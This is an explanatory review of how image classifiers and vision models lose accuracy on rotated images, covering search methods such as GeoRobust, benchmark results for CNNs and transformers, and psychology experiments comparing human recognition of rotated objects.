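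*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an alternative called GeoRobust, which divides the permitted range into thirds and tests the network at the middle of each. It then repeats this process on the parts that could contain the worst result. Because it keeps returning to large parts it has barely explored, it doesn't get stuck at a result that is the worst only among those nearby.

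GeoRobust measures each result by its margin, the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means a wrong answer. The method also estimates how low the margin could fall at untested angles. Suppose the margin is 3 in the middle of a 10-degree interval, and the steepest change found so far is 0.4 per degree. The ends are 5 degrees away, so the margin should not fall below 3 − 5 × 0.4 = 1, and the network should make no errors anywhere in the interval. Because the steepness estimate comes from angles already tested, the method could still miss a sharper dip between them.

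For rotation alone, such a sophisticated search may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that scored 74% on unaltered images, using rotations of up to 20 degrees. GeoRobust, grid search and random search with enough attempts all reduced its accuracy to 58%. Random search was slightly less effective only when they added shifts and changes of size, reducing accuracy to 49%, compared with 46% for the other two methods.

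*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports similar results from tests of an aircraft vision system with camera rolls ranging from 2 to 30 degrees. Gradient search again got stuck and did no better than random search, while GeoRobust found the most failures at every range.

### Missing corners and black triangles

The black-border experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, described earlier, ruled out lost corners as the main cause of the drop. But the border also made the network far more sensitive to shifts. Worst-case accuracy under shifts alone was 28.0%, compared with 60.4% without the border, and under rotations and shifts together it was 15.4%. This is possibly because the border appeared in much the same place throughout training, so a displaced border was unfamiliar. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many percentage points of the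 drop on ordinary photographs come from missing corners.

The black triangles may themselves lower accuracy, so Engstrom and colleagues tested their effect on CIFAR-10 by filling the gaps with a mirror image of the photograph. With random rotations and shifts, a standard network scored 60.8% with black fill and 66.4% with mirrored fill, so the black fill may account for about six points of the average loss. In the worst case, mirrored fill did not help, with accuracy at 5.4% compared with 8.1% for black fill. They did not run the mirrored test on ImageNet, where objects are larger and more detailed.

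Boominathan, Srinivas and Babu (2016) pointed out in *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* that cropping away the gaps makes a picture look zoomed in once software stretches it back to full size. After a 45-degree rotation, the largest upright square that fits inside a square photograph has half the photograph's area, so objects appear about 1.4 times as wide. A test that crops this way measures the combined effect of rotation and enlargement. Boominathan and colleagues avoided this by rotating only the central circle of each image.

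### Rotation in other networks and newer models

The drop is not peculiar to ResNets and VGG-16. Wang and colleagues used GeoRobust to test 18 ImageNet classifiers against combinations of rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to about 22 pixels and changes of size up to 10%. Here is a selection of the results, including vision transformers of several designs:

| Network | Type | Unaltered | Worst combination found |
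|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CNN | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 78.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | transformer | 75.6% | 23.4% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | transformer | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | transformer | 83.4% | 49.2% |
| Swin | transformer | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| Large BEiT | transformer | 85.6% | 65.6% |

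Wang and colleagues concluded that networks with more parameters (the numbers set by training) tend to be more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. But ResNet-50 did much better than Swin, which has more than three times as many parameters, and ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101. The two smaller ViTs are about the same size, yet the one with larger patches kept far less of its accuracy. Neither CNNs nor transformers had a consistent advantage. The test combined three transformations, so it cannot show how much of each drop came from rotation.

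High accuracy on upright photographs does not reliably predict robustness to rotation. Swin and ResNet-101 were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, but nearly 20 points apart in the worst case. Even Large BEiT, the best of the 18 classifiers, lost 20 points.

Tests of a network's internal features help explain why classifiers do worse on rotated images. Boominathan and colleagues used AlexNet's features to search a collection of holiday photographs for images similar to a query image. The results got worse as they rotated the query, as expected if rotation changes an image's features. They then rotated the query and the whole collection by the same angle. If rotation had only changed the features in a consistent way, the search should have worked as well as it did with upright images. The results still got worse with angle, though more slowly, so AlexNet's features were less informative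 for rotated images.

Later models with much more training data have a similar weakness. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports results for DINOv2 on segmentation, the task of labeling each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The score is the area where the labeled and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the kinds of object, so a perfect score is 1. The experimenters altered a photograph, calculated its features, reversed the alteration on the feature map, and used a simple classifier to label the result. If DINOv2 were equivariant, the alteration would not have changed the score.

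DINOv2 scored 0.762 on unaltered photographs and 0.760 on shifted ones. Its score fell to 0.456 after a quarter turn, a loss of 40%, and to 0.476 after a top-to-bottom flip. A version without position encodings scored 0.436 after a quarter turn, so the encodings were not the main cause of this drop. The patch embedding and the features the model learned from mostly upright photographs are more likely causes.

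DINOv2 may be more sensitive to rotation than other recent models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares five image encoders, the parts of larger systems that turn an image into a list of numbers. It compares each encoder's lists for the original and rotated images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower as the directions diverge. Similarity fell as the angle increased for all five encoders. It fell most steeply for DINOv2 and stayed relatively high for SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, and for the encoder of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. These results cannot be converted into error rates, because a change in the numbers does not always change the label, but they suggest that recent models differ considerably in their sensitivity to rotation.

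The hardest angle also differs between systems. *ContextShift* (2026) reports tests of object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, on scenes with one object rotated. Performance on that object dropped sharply at 45 and 90 degrees, partly recovered near 180 degrees, and fell again towards 270 degrees. The paper's explanation is that a half turn preserves an object's coarse structure, while other rotations disturb the horizontal and vertical patterns that detectors use to propose boxes. VGG-16 also classified upside-down animals well, but ResNet-101 had its lowest accuracy at around 160 degrees. Testing at a single angle, such as 180 degrees, could therefore give a misleading comparison of how well two systems tolerate rotation overall.

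In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute these failures partly to photographers' habit of taking pictures of upright objects from familiar viewpoints. Their example is SAM, a widely used segmentation model, which can leave out parts of a sideways object. The models in these newer tests were released between 2021 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the most recent ones, but training on a very large dataset was evidently not enough to remove the problem.

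### Accidental tilt and deliberate attacks

Software, as well as a crooked camera, can accidentally rotate a photograph. Many cameras save a photograph in the orientation of the sensor and add a tag that records which way up to display it. According to *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), a study of five models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from several photographs, software often ignores this tag. A correctly tagged photograph looked upright to the user but reached four of the models sideways. When the tag was missing or wrong, all five received a sideways image. A photograph can be given the same quarter turn on its way to a classifier.

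For accidents like these, the relevant figure is the average accuracy over the angles that actually occur. If *p(θ)* is the share of photographs that arrive at angle *θ*, and *A(θ)* is the network's accuracy at that angle, the expected accuracy is

Σ_θ p(θ) A(θ)

If 95% of photographs reach ResNet-101 upright and the other 5% arrive at its hardest angle, its expected accuracy is 0.95 × 81.7% + 0.05 × 66.8%, or about 81.0%. Overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, although the error rate on the rotated photographs nearly doubles. A company that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem, even if it always affected the same users or the same type of camera.

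The random-rotation figures in the table at the start of this section are based on every permitted angle being equally likely. Most hand-held photographs are probably tilted by only a few degrees, so ResNet-50's drop from 76.0% to 67.9% likely overstates how much accuracy it loses to tilt in everyday use. A camera on a drone or a tumbling object could produce a much wider spread of angles, and a test limited to 30 degrees would be too mild for those cases.

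Gradient search requires access to the network's internal weights, but grid search and worst-of-10 use only its outputs. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter could therefore test rotated copies until one succeeded. Based on the figures from Engstrom and colleagues, ResNet-50 would probably still be right roughly 47.8% of the time with ten attempts per image by the attacker, and 31.4% with hundreds. Larger rotations or other changes to the image might reduce accuracy further.

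Rotation attacks are harder to carry out precisely in the physical world. A person holding a printed picture up to a camera cannot easily set its angle to within two degrees, and a small error may spoil the attack because harmful angles are scattered among harmless ones. Images that are misclassified over a wide range of angles remain vulnerable, since the attack does not require a precise angle.

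Low worst-case accuracy can also cause problems when nobody is attacking. A moving robot may photograph the same object at many slightly different tilts within a few seconds. If the robot reacts to every label, a single wrong one can make it swerve or stop. Its chance of labeling every photo correctly may be closer to the worst-of-10 figure than to the average accuracy for one image.

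## How people recognise rotated images

Experiments on spotting animals in photographs provide the best evidence that rotation barely affects human recognition. People also name tilted objects accurately when they have time to look, but more slowly than upright ones. Rotation causes more difficulty when shapes are unfamiliar or shown very briefly.

### Finding animals in rotated scenes

Guyonneau, Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), in *Animals roll around the clock*, flashed two natural scenes side by side and asked people to move their eyes to the one containing an animal. The scenes appeared at 16 orientations. Accuracy and reaction times varied little across orientations.

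*Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* reports results for the same kind of task without rotation. People looked to the correct side on 80.9% of trials (chance was 50%), with a median reaction time of 181 milliseconds. The fastest reliable responses took 120 milliseconds. Accuracy of around 80% has room to fall if rotation makes the task harder, so stable accuracy is stronger evidence that people tolerate rotation than it would be if everyone scored close to 100%.

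People may not find other objects as easily as animals at every angle, though. When they had to look for vehicles instead, accuracy was 63.2% and the median reaction time was 207 milliseconds. Their quickest eye movements tended to go to the animal, even though it was the wrong answer.

Guyonneau and colleagues also wanted to know what information people use when they respond this fast. One suggestion was the overall distribution of edge orientations, meaning how many of a scene's edges are horizontal, vertical or diagonal, regardless of where they are. Suppose 40% of the edges are horizontal, 30% are vertical and 15% run along each diagonal. Turning the picture upside down leaves these percentages unchanged, because each edge keeps its orientation, so experiments with upside-down pictures couldn't test the idea. A 45-degree turn, however, cuts the share of horizontal and vertical edges from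 70% to 30%.

If people relied on these percentages, their accuracy should have varied with the angle. It hardly did, so Guyonneau and colleagues concluded that this kind of detection cannot depend on the overall distribution. The result doesn't rule out a cruder statistic that rotation doesn't change, such as how uneven the percentages are. Guyonneau and colleagues suggest that people use local combinations of features that indicate an animal, such as an eye surrounded by fur.

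Turning a scene upside down does have a small effect on a similar task. Rousselet, Macé and Fabre-Thorpe (2003), in *Is it an animal?*, showed 24 people photographs for about 23 milliseconds each, with no mask afterwards. They lifted a finger when they saw the target, which was an animal in some blocks of trials and a human face in others. Half the photographs were upside down, and nobody saw the same one twice. A second experiment, also with 24 people, used only close-ups.

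| Target | Upright | Upside down | Extra time when upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 96.3% | 94.8% | 13 ms |
| Human face | 96.4% | 94.7% | 23 ms |
| Animal face, close-up | 97.9% | 96.9% | 10 ms |
| Human face, close-up | 97.7% | 97.2% | 14 ms |

These losses are all below two percentage points, but accuracy was so high that even a small drop can mean a large relative increase in errors. For animals in the first experiment, errors rose from 3.7% to 5.2%, an increase of about 40%. Inversion also changed the kind of mistake people made. They more often reported an animal when there wasn't one, and they missed more human faces.

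### Naming tilted objects

The angle of an image clearly affects how quickly people can name an object, a task that requires more than noticing that it is an animal. Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, asked 16 students to name 36 watercolour drawings as quickly as possible. Each drawing stayed on the screen until the student answered. The first time they saw the drawings, students took 129 milliseconds longer to name upside-down ones than upright ones.

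Rotation slowed recognition more in a second experiment with black-and-white outlines, where a 120-degree rotation added 280 milliseconds. Colour may have helped in the first experiment, since a carrot is orange at any angle. People recognised upside-down outlines faster than expected from the trend at smaller angles. Jolicoeur suggested that this was because some of the objects, such as a television set, look nearly the same upside down.

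This difficulty barely affected accuracy. Error rates ranged from 3.0% to 5.0% in the first experiment and from 2.5% to 3.9% in the second, with no consistent relation to the angle. These figures overstate how often people gave the wrong name, because Jolicoeur also counted hesitations and stray noises as errors.

Practice reduced the delay caused by rotation only for the objects people had practised. In a third experiment, 36 students named one set of objects five times, at a different angle each time, and then named a new set. The evidence that practice reduced the delay was weaker than in the first two experiments. But the delay for the new objects was at least as large as it had initially been for the first set, so the students had not acquired a general skill for reading tilted pictures. Rotation also slowed the naming of objects familiar from everyday life about as much as that of objects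 people rarely encounter.

### Learning new shapes

Researchers who test people with drawings of real objects can't easily know which angles those people have already seen. Tarr and Pinker (1989) avoided this problem in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition* by inventing letter-like shapes. The shapes all contained similar lines and corners in different arrangements, so people couldn't identify one from a single detail. Twelve people learned three upright shapes, called Kip, Kef and Kor, and then identified them at four angles by pressing keys.

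At first, each degree of rotation from upright added 3.62 milliseconds to recognition time, or about 326 milliseconds for a quarter turn. After 12 blocks of practice, each degree added 1.04 milliseconds. Tarr and Pinker then introduced four new angles without warning. Each degree added 2.07 milliseconds at the new angles but only 1.23 at the old ones. After two more blocks, the increase at the new angles had also fallen, to 1.05 milliseconds per degree.

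Another group practised at 0, 105 and 210 degrees and then saw the shapes at every multiple of 15 degrees. Their responses generally slowed with distance from the nearest practised angle. A shape at 225 degrees, for example, was far from upright but only 15 degrees from a practised view. The exception was shapes between 60 and 120 degrees, which people seemed to compare with the upright view even when the practised view at 105 degrees was closer.

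These results show more clearly than Jolicoeur's that the benefit of practice can be specific to an angle as well as to an object. However, the shapes were designed to have no convenient distinguishing features, and most real objects have many. Someone who knows that the zebra is the only striped animal in a set can recognise it by its stripes at any angle.

### Upside-down faces

Faces are the usual example of images that people find hard to recognise upside down, but the difficulty depends on the task. In *From upright to upside-down presentation*, people distinguished faces from houses at eight angles. They were correct about 94% of the time for both, and rotation had no detectable effect on accuracy. Response times varied with the angle but did not rise steadily as the picture turned further from upright.

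Almost any glimpse of an eye or a window would be enough to choose between only two quite different categories. Identifying a particular person is harder because all faces have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, so a viewer has to notice small differences in the parts and the spacing between them. Rousselet and colleagues explain that many psychologists believe people process this overall configuration efficiently in upright faces, and that inversion disrupts this processing.

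Rousselet and colleagues propose a simpler alternative: faces use the same recognition system as other objects, but the neurons that respond to them have become more closely tuned to the upright position. Their data can't show which explanation is right, since nobody in the experiments had to say whose face it was. People could detect upside-down faces almost perfectly and still have real difficulty recognising a person from one. The larger effect of inversion on faces than on animals was also only about 10 milliseconds in the first experiment and smaller in the second.

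### Competing explanations

Tarr and Pinker distinguish theories of recognition by what people keep in memory and how they match it with a new image. On one view, people remember descriptions that don't depend on orientation. These could be lists of features, such as a colour or a closed loop, or descriptions of how an object's parts are arranged around its own axis. Recognition should then take the same time at every angle.

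This fits the stable results for animals and older experiments, reviewed by Tarr and Pinker, in which people named rotated letters almost as quickly as upright ones. But it doesn't easily explain why naming time rises steadily with the angle of rotation when people first see a drawing. People could need longer to find the axis of a tilted object, though this is unlikely for the shapes Tarr and Pinker used. Each shape had a small foot to mark the bottom, and people were still much slower at larger angles.

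People might instead store separate views of an object at the angles where they have seen it. Stored views explain why Tarr and Pinker's participants became fast at practised angles and slowed down again at new ones. They don't explain a result from Jolicoeur and Milliken (1989), who had people name some objects only upright and others at various angles, mixed together. Practice with upright views reduced the later effect of rotation as much as practice with rotated views did. Seeing an object upright shouldn't have helped if the benefit came only from storing tilted views.

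The findings may seem to conflict because people learn different things from different sets of pictures. Repeatedly naming an object with a distinctive feature may teach people to use that feature, which then helps at angles they haven't practised. Tarr and Pinker's shapes had no such features. The surrounding pictures may matter too, since Jolicoeur and Milliken concluded that people encode objects differently depending on the context they see them in.

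A third explanation is mental rotation, in which people imagine the object turning until it matches a view in memory. This takes longer for larger angles. Jolicoeur tested the idea by asking people whether a rotated animal or other object would face left or right if it were upright, a task widely thought to require mental rotation. Between 0 and 120 degrees, response times rose with the angle at about the same rate as when people named objects they were seeing for the first time. The similar timing makes it plausible that people also use mental rotation to name objects, but doesn't prove it.

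Tarr and Pinker found that people took the same time to name mirror images of shapes they had learned, whatever the angle. Mental rotation could still explain this, because a flat shape can always be matched to its mirror image by flipping it 180 degrees in depth, like turning a playing card face down. The shape's tilt changes only the axis of the flip. If people take this shortest route, naming time should be constant.

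Mental rotation is too slow to explain how people find animals. At the initial rate for Tarr and Pinker's shapes, a half turn would take about 650 milliseconds, more than three times the median reaction time for finding an upright animal with an eye movement. Even at the rate after practice, a half turn would take 187 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to see the picture and move the eyes.

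Rousselet and colleagues explain the small delay for inverted scenes without mental rotation. They assume that a person responds once enough neural activity favouring an answer has built up. More neurons respond to upright animals than to upside-down ones, so the activity builds up faster for upright pictures. If a decision requires 100 units of activity, it takes 100 milliseconds at one unit per millisecond and about 111 milliseconds at 0.9 units per millisecond. The earliest reliable responses in the first experiment came at 260 milliseconds for both orientations, and accuracy then rose more slowly for inverted pictures, as this account predicts.

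Another proposal is that people recognise a tilted object immediately but sometimes check the answer by mental rotation before responding. This would explain why tilted objects take longer to name even if recognition itself doesn't depend on orientation. It would not explain errors that increase with the angle when people have unlimited time to answer, because checking should make their answers more accurate.

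None of these explanations accounts for all the evidence, and people may well use several methods. Tarr and Pinker favour a combination of stored views and mental rotation, in which people mentally rotate a new image to the nearest stored view, or sometimes to the upright one. With four evenly spaced views, people would never need to rotate an image more than 45 degrees, which Tarr and Pinker estimate would take about 100 milliseconds.

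They later allowed for orientation-free descriptions, but only of how an object's parts are arranged along a single dimension. *Viewer-Centered and Object-Centered Representations in the Recognition of Naturalistic Line Drawings* reports support for this idea with familiar objects. For example, people might be able to recognise a lamp at any angle from the order of its parts from one end to the other. Their ability to distinguish two shapes whose parts differ in both height and left-right position would still depend on orientation.

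### When the brain's responses become tolerant of rotation

Reaction times include the time needed to choose and make a response, so they measure visual processing only indirectly. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2026) followed this processing more directly using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Sixteen people watched pictures of 60 objects at eight orientations, 45 degrees apart. Each picture was shown for 33 milliseconds, at a rate of either 5 or 20 pictures a second.

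The researchers trained a statistical classifier to identify the object from the EEG signals. In one test, they trained and tested it on signals from pictures at the same angle. In the other, they trained it on seven angles and tested it on the eighth, so it could succeed only if an object produced some similar activity at different angles. The table shows roughly how long after a picture appeared there was clear evidence of above-chance performance, and when performance peaked.

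| Pictures per second | Same angle, first evidence | Same angle, peak | New angle, first evidence | New angle, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84 ms | 116 ms | 92 ms | 192 ms |
| 20 | 96 ms | 116 ms | 112 ms | 120 ms |

At the slower rate, information that carried over to a new angle appeared within 100 milliseconds but was strongest almost 100 milliseconds later. The activity at the later peak differed from the earlier activity, since a classifier trained on one did not work on the other. The fastest eye movements towards animals begin after about 120 milliseconds, which is too early for the later peak to guide them, so they probably depend on the early information.

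An object keeps its colour and overall brightness when it turns, so the classifier might have relied on those rather than on recognition. Moerel and colleagues tested this by statistically removing similarities that the early stages of a vision network could explain. Information shared across angles still appeared at about 104 milliseconds and peaked at 184 milliseconds for the slower stream.

At 20 pictures a second, each new picture interrupts processing of the last one after 50 milliseconds. The classifier performed worse at this rate and showed no obvious late peak for new angles. Performance also fell when the classifier worked with a single angle, so the interruption seems to have harmed object processing more generally. The result therefore does not establish that tolerance of rotation needs extra processing time.

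Each person in the experiment also saw every object 240 times, which is unusually often. They were watching for a change in a small target at the centre of the screen and never had to identify the objects. Practice reduces how much rotation slows people down in naming tasks, so the brain may take longer with a new object. The classifier was also more accurate at a familiar angle than at a new one, so the brain's response still depended partly on orientation.

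Recordings from the visual cortex of mice suggest that tolerance to rotation builds up gradually from one visual area to the next. In four visual areas, some aspects of the activity of large groups of neurons changed with an image's rotation while others stayed the same, and the activity was more invariant in the higher areas. One interpretation is that the activity is equivariant, meaning that it changes predictably as the image rotates, and that later areas use this regularity to produce a more stable response. It is not yet known whether the human brain does the same.

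### When people are barely affected

Jolicoeur reports that in an earlier experiment with Landau, which showed letters and digits very briefly before a mask, people made steadily more identification errors as the characters turned further from upright. This result differs from the animal experiments, which might suggest that people need only a glimpse to cope with rotation. According to Tarr and Pinker, Jolicoeur and Landau estimated that 15 milliseconds of extra viewing would compensate for a half turn. That is close to the 13-millisecond delay for upside-down animals, but the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

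Rotation causes a similar loss of accuracy with faint line drawings of familiar objects. After seeing a drawing for 28 or 42 milliseconds, followed immediately by a mask, people chose the object's name correctly from three options 80% of the time when it was upright, 69% at 60 degrees and 65% upside down. They had no time limit for answering, so double-checking does not easily explain the loss. The advantage of upright and slightly tilted drawings was larger when the wrong options looked similar to the object, such as a goat and a donkey for a deer, than when they did not, such as a bowl and a bow.

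A short exposure alone doesn't cause this loss. Rousselet and colleagues showed their photographs for even less time, and people still scored about 95% when the photographs were upside down. The pictures were clear, no mask followed them, and people only had to detect a broad category. Results under these conditions support the claim that rotation barely affects human accuracy. So does people's accuracy, though not their speed, at naming familiar objects with unlimited viewing time. The claim is much weaker for newly learned shapes, for similar-looking objects seen briefly before a mask, and for telling people's faces apart.

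If a person takes an extra quarter of a second to recognise a tilted picture but still answers correctly, the delay doesn't affect their accuracy score. An experiment that allows unlimited viewing time and measures only accuracy can therefore make human recognition look less dependent on orientation than it is.

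## People and networks tested on the same images

Whether people or networks are better at recognising the same rotated images depends on the type of rotation and on how long people can look. People beat the CNNs of 2018 at recognising photographs rotated in the image plane, but the best models of 2021 did better than people who saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second. When objects were rotated in depth and people had unlimited time, people were almost perfect and most models were much less accurate. Even when their accuracy was similar, people and networks tended to fail on different images.

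### Photographs turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees

Geirhos and colleagues tested 12 image distortions in 2018, including rotation, with five or six people in most of the experiments. In the rotation experiment, each person judged 1,280 greyscale photographs, 320 at each of the four angles. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. The networks were three CNNs trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

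People did better than the networks on rotated images, and their lead was larger than on low-contrast photographs, where they were only slightly ahead. People and networks did about equally well when the only change was from colour to greyscale, so the missing colour probably doesn't explain the gap on rotated images.

The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the upright colour versions, while people were seeing them for the first time. This favoured the networks, which makes the human advantage more convincing. But it also makes the networks' drop in accuracy on rotated photographs hard to interpret, because familiarity may have helped them more with the upright ones.

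The networks may also do worse at angles other than the four tested. Jérémie and Perrinet found that VGG-16 did best at multiples of 90 degrees, so photographs tilted by 30 or 45 degrees might have produced a larger gap between networks and people. People might have found those angles harder too, but the experiment can't show either effect because it didn't include them.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, including the rotated photographs. The models included ordinary CNNs, vision transformers and networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. Ninety people made 85,120 judgements in all. Four of them did the rotation experiment, again completing 1,280 trials each and seeing each image for 200 milliseconds before a mask appeared.

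This time the best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including rotation. The table lists some of the models, with scores averaged over all 17 sets. Error consistency, explained below, measures the extent to which a model's errors fell on the same images as people's.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |
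| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.17 |

On average, the large vision transformer did better than people, and Noisy Student did better by a wide margin. But Noisy Student had an advantage on rotation because, according to Ollikka and colleagues, its training included artificially rotated pictures. Its high score therefore doesn't show that it could handle a transformation that wasn't in its training. Not every newer model improved. A quarter turn cut the accuracy of adversarially trained models by 50%.

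The 2021 comparison used the same photographs as the 2018 one, so most of the models had probably trained on the upright originals. That advantage makes the human win in 2018 more impressive and the models' win in 2021 less so. People also saw each image only briefly, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have scored higher with more time.

### Failing on the same images

Different people saw different photographs in the 2018 experiments, so the results couldn't show how far people and networks failed on the same images. For the 2021 study, the researchers showed everyone in an experiment the same photographs, which let them compare answers image by image.

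The simplest comparison is the share of images on which two observers get the same result, either both right or both wrong. This share is misleadingly high when both are accurate. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must get the same result on at least 90% of images, even if they are never wrong on the same image.

Error consistency corrects for this by asking how much agreement the two accuracies would produce by chance. If the observers are right on shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the images, and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

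c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the observed agreement is *c_obs*, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two observers who each get 80 of 100 images right, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their error consistency then depends on how many errors they share:

| Both wrong | Both right | Same result | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 images | 60 images | 60% | −0.25 |
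| 4 images | 64 images | 68% | 0 |
| 12 images | 72 images | 84% | 0.50 |
| 20 images | 80 images | 100% | 1 |

A value of 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance, and 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images.

The maximum error consistency is lower when the observers differ in accuracy, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a person gets 98 of 100 images right and a network gets 70. Their results overlap most when the network also gets the person's two errors wrong. They are then both right or both wrong on 72 images, but chance alone would produce 69.2 such matches, so error consistency is only 0.09. A low value would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the two see alike. Error consistency is more informative when their accuracy is similar, which is one reason to test people under difficult conditions.

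On images such as sketches, some models trained on very large datasets made errors almost as similar to people's as one person's errors were to another's. But rotated images were among the 12 image sets on which the best models beat people, and on those sets more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. Noisy Student had the highest overall accuracy of the 52 models but a lower error consistency with people than ResNet-50.

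Most models agreed closely, even when their designs were quite different. On sketches, the error consistency was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. It fell to 0.44 between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet repainted in the style of various artworks. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts and so make the same mistakes. They didn't run this comparison on rotated photographs, but training on upright pictures could plausibly have a similar effect there.

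Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data with a different set of models. Because they objected to averaging over easy and hard distortions, they grouped 65 conditions by how much each one lowered people's accuracy. They also measured whether two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong label. Error consistency doesn't distinguish two people who both call a dog a cat from a person who calls it a cat and a network that calls it a chair.

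Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently similar to people. CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, but the reverse was true on very difficult ones. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. The image groups mix rotation with blur, noise and other distortions, so the rankings may not hold for rotation alone.

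### Which transformations are hardest

The same kinds of change can make recognition harder for both people and networks, even when the two fail on different images. In *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation Make Object Recognition Harder*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) compared changes of position and size with rotations in the plane and in depth. Across ten experiments, 89 people sorted computer-generated pictures into cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, or in some experiments into just two of these.

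The researchers used four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, they rotated objects by up to 90 degrees in either direction, both in the plane and in depth, and changed their size and position by up to 60%. Some pictures had a plain grey background and others a randomly chosen natural scene. In the main experiments, each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 25 milliseconds and then a mask.

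To find out how much each transformation contributed to errors, the researchers held one constant while the other three varied. At the hardest level with natural backgrounds, removing rotation in depth raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so rotation in depth must have caused many of the errors. With grey backgrounds and no rotation in depth, accuracy stayed at around 95% at every level.

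Changes of size were the next hardest, followed by image-plane rotation and then changes of position. People were also good at recognising objects that had only moved or rotated in the image plane, even when they saw them for just 12.5 milliseconds. But each of these very brief conditions had only five sessions, so small differences between them are uncertain.

AlexNet and VGG-19 showed a similar pattern, and were more accurate than people. With only one transformation at a time, their accuracy was close to 100% at all levels. Other researchers have measured large drops in accuracy, but with a very different kind of test.

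Kheradpisheh and colleagues trained a new classifier on the output of each network's last convolutional layer, using 1,200 pictures with the same transformations as the test pictures. The classifier could therefore learn how the network represented a tilted motorcycle. Each kind of object had only about 16 models, so many test pictures must have shown objects that also appeared in training. People had 40 practice trials with feedback.

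The networks' high scores show that their features still contained enough information to distinguish four categories after rotation, but not that their original classifiers, trained mainly on upright photographs, would have used that information correctly. VGG-19 could therefore do very well in this test and still do worse than people on the rotated photographs in the 2018 experiment.

The order of difficulty also depends on the ranges the researchers chose. A 90-degree rotation and a 60% change in size can't be measured in the same unit. The objects never turned fully upside down in the image plane, and a wider range of angles might have made that kind of rotation look harder. The researchers also rotated only the object and kept the background upright, whereas Geirhos and colleagues rotated the whole photograph.

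Agreement about which rotations are harder is much weaker evidence of similar vision than agreement about individual images. If a person and a network both recognise 95% of tilted objects and 75% of objects rotated in depth, rotation in depth is harder for both, but they could still make nearly all their errors on different objects. Kheradpisheh and colleagues caution that people and networks may handle the same difficulties in different ways.

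### Objects rotated in depth

Two studies of rotation in depth tested networks without testing people on the same pictures. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on computer-generated objects. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% when the objects were in unusual poses. Noisy Student did best, with a drop of 14.5%. Every network did worse when objects were resized as well as rotated. Ollikka and colleagues note that Alcorn and colleagues had also found a substantial drop in accuracy in 2019.

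In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) rotated in depth 176 objects from 16 categories. They showed each picture to 15 participants for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People were consistently more accurate than the average of the networks.

The viewing angle affected people and networks similarly. Both were less accurate when an object was turned sideways, and even less accurate when it was shown from above or below. These views can hide the parts that make an object easy to identify, which would affect any observer, so the similarity doesn't imply that people and networks recognise objects by the same method.

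People and networks made quite different errors. Error consistency was lowest between people and networks, higher between two people, and highest between two networks. This matches the 2021 results for other distortions, though a few networks didn't fit the pattern.

Each person completed 1,280 trials after practice and saw each object about seven times on average. People may have become familiar with some of the objects and recognised them more easily in later views, while the networks could not learn during the test. It is unclear how much this helped, but the design doesn't measure recognition of objects seen for the first time.

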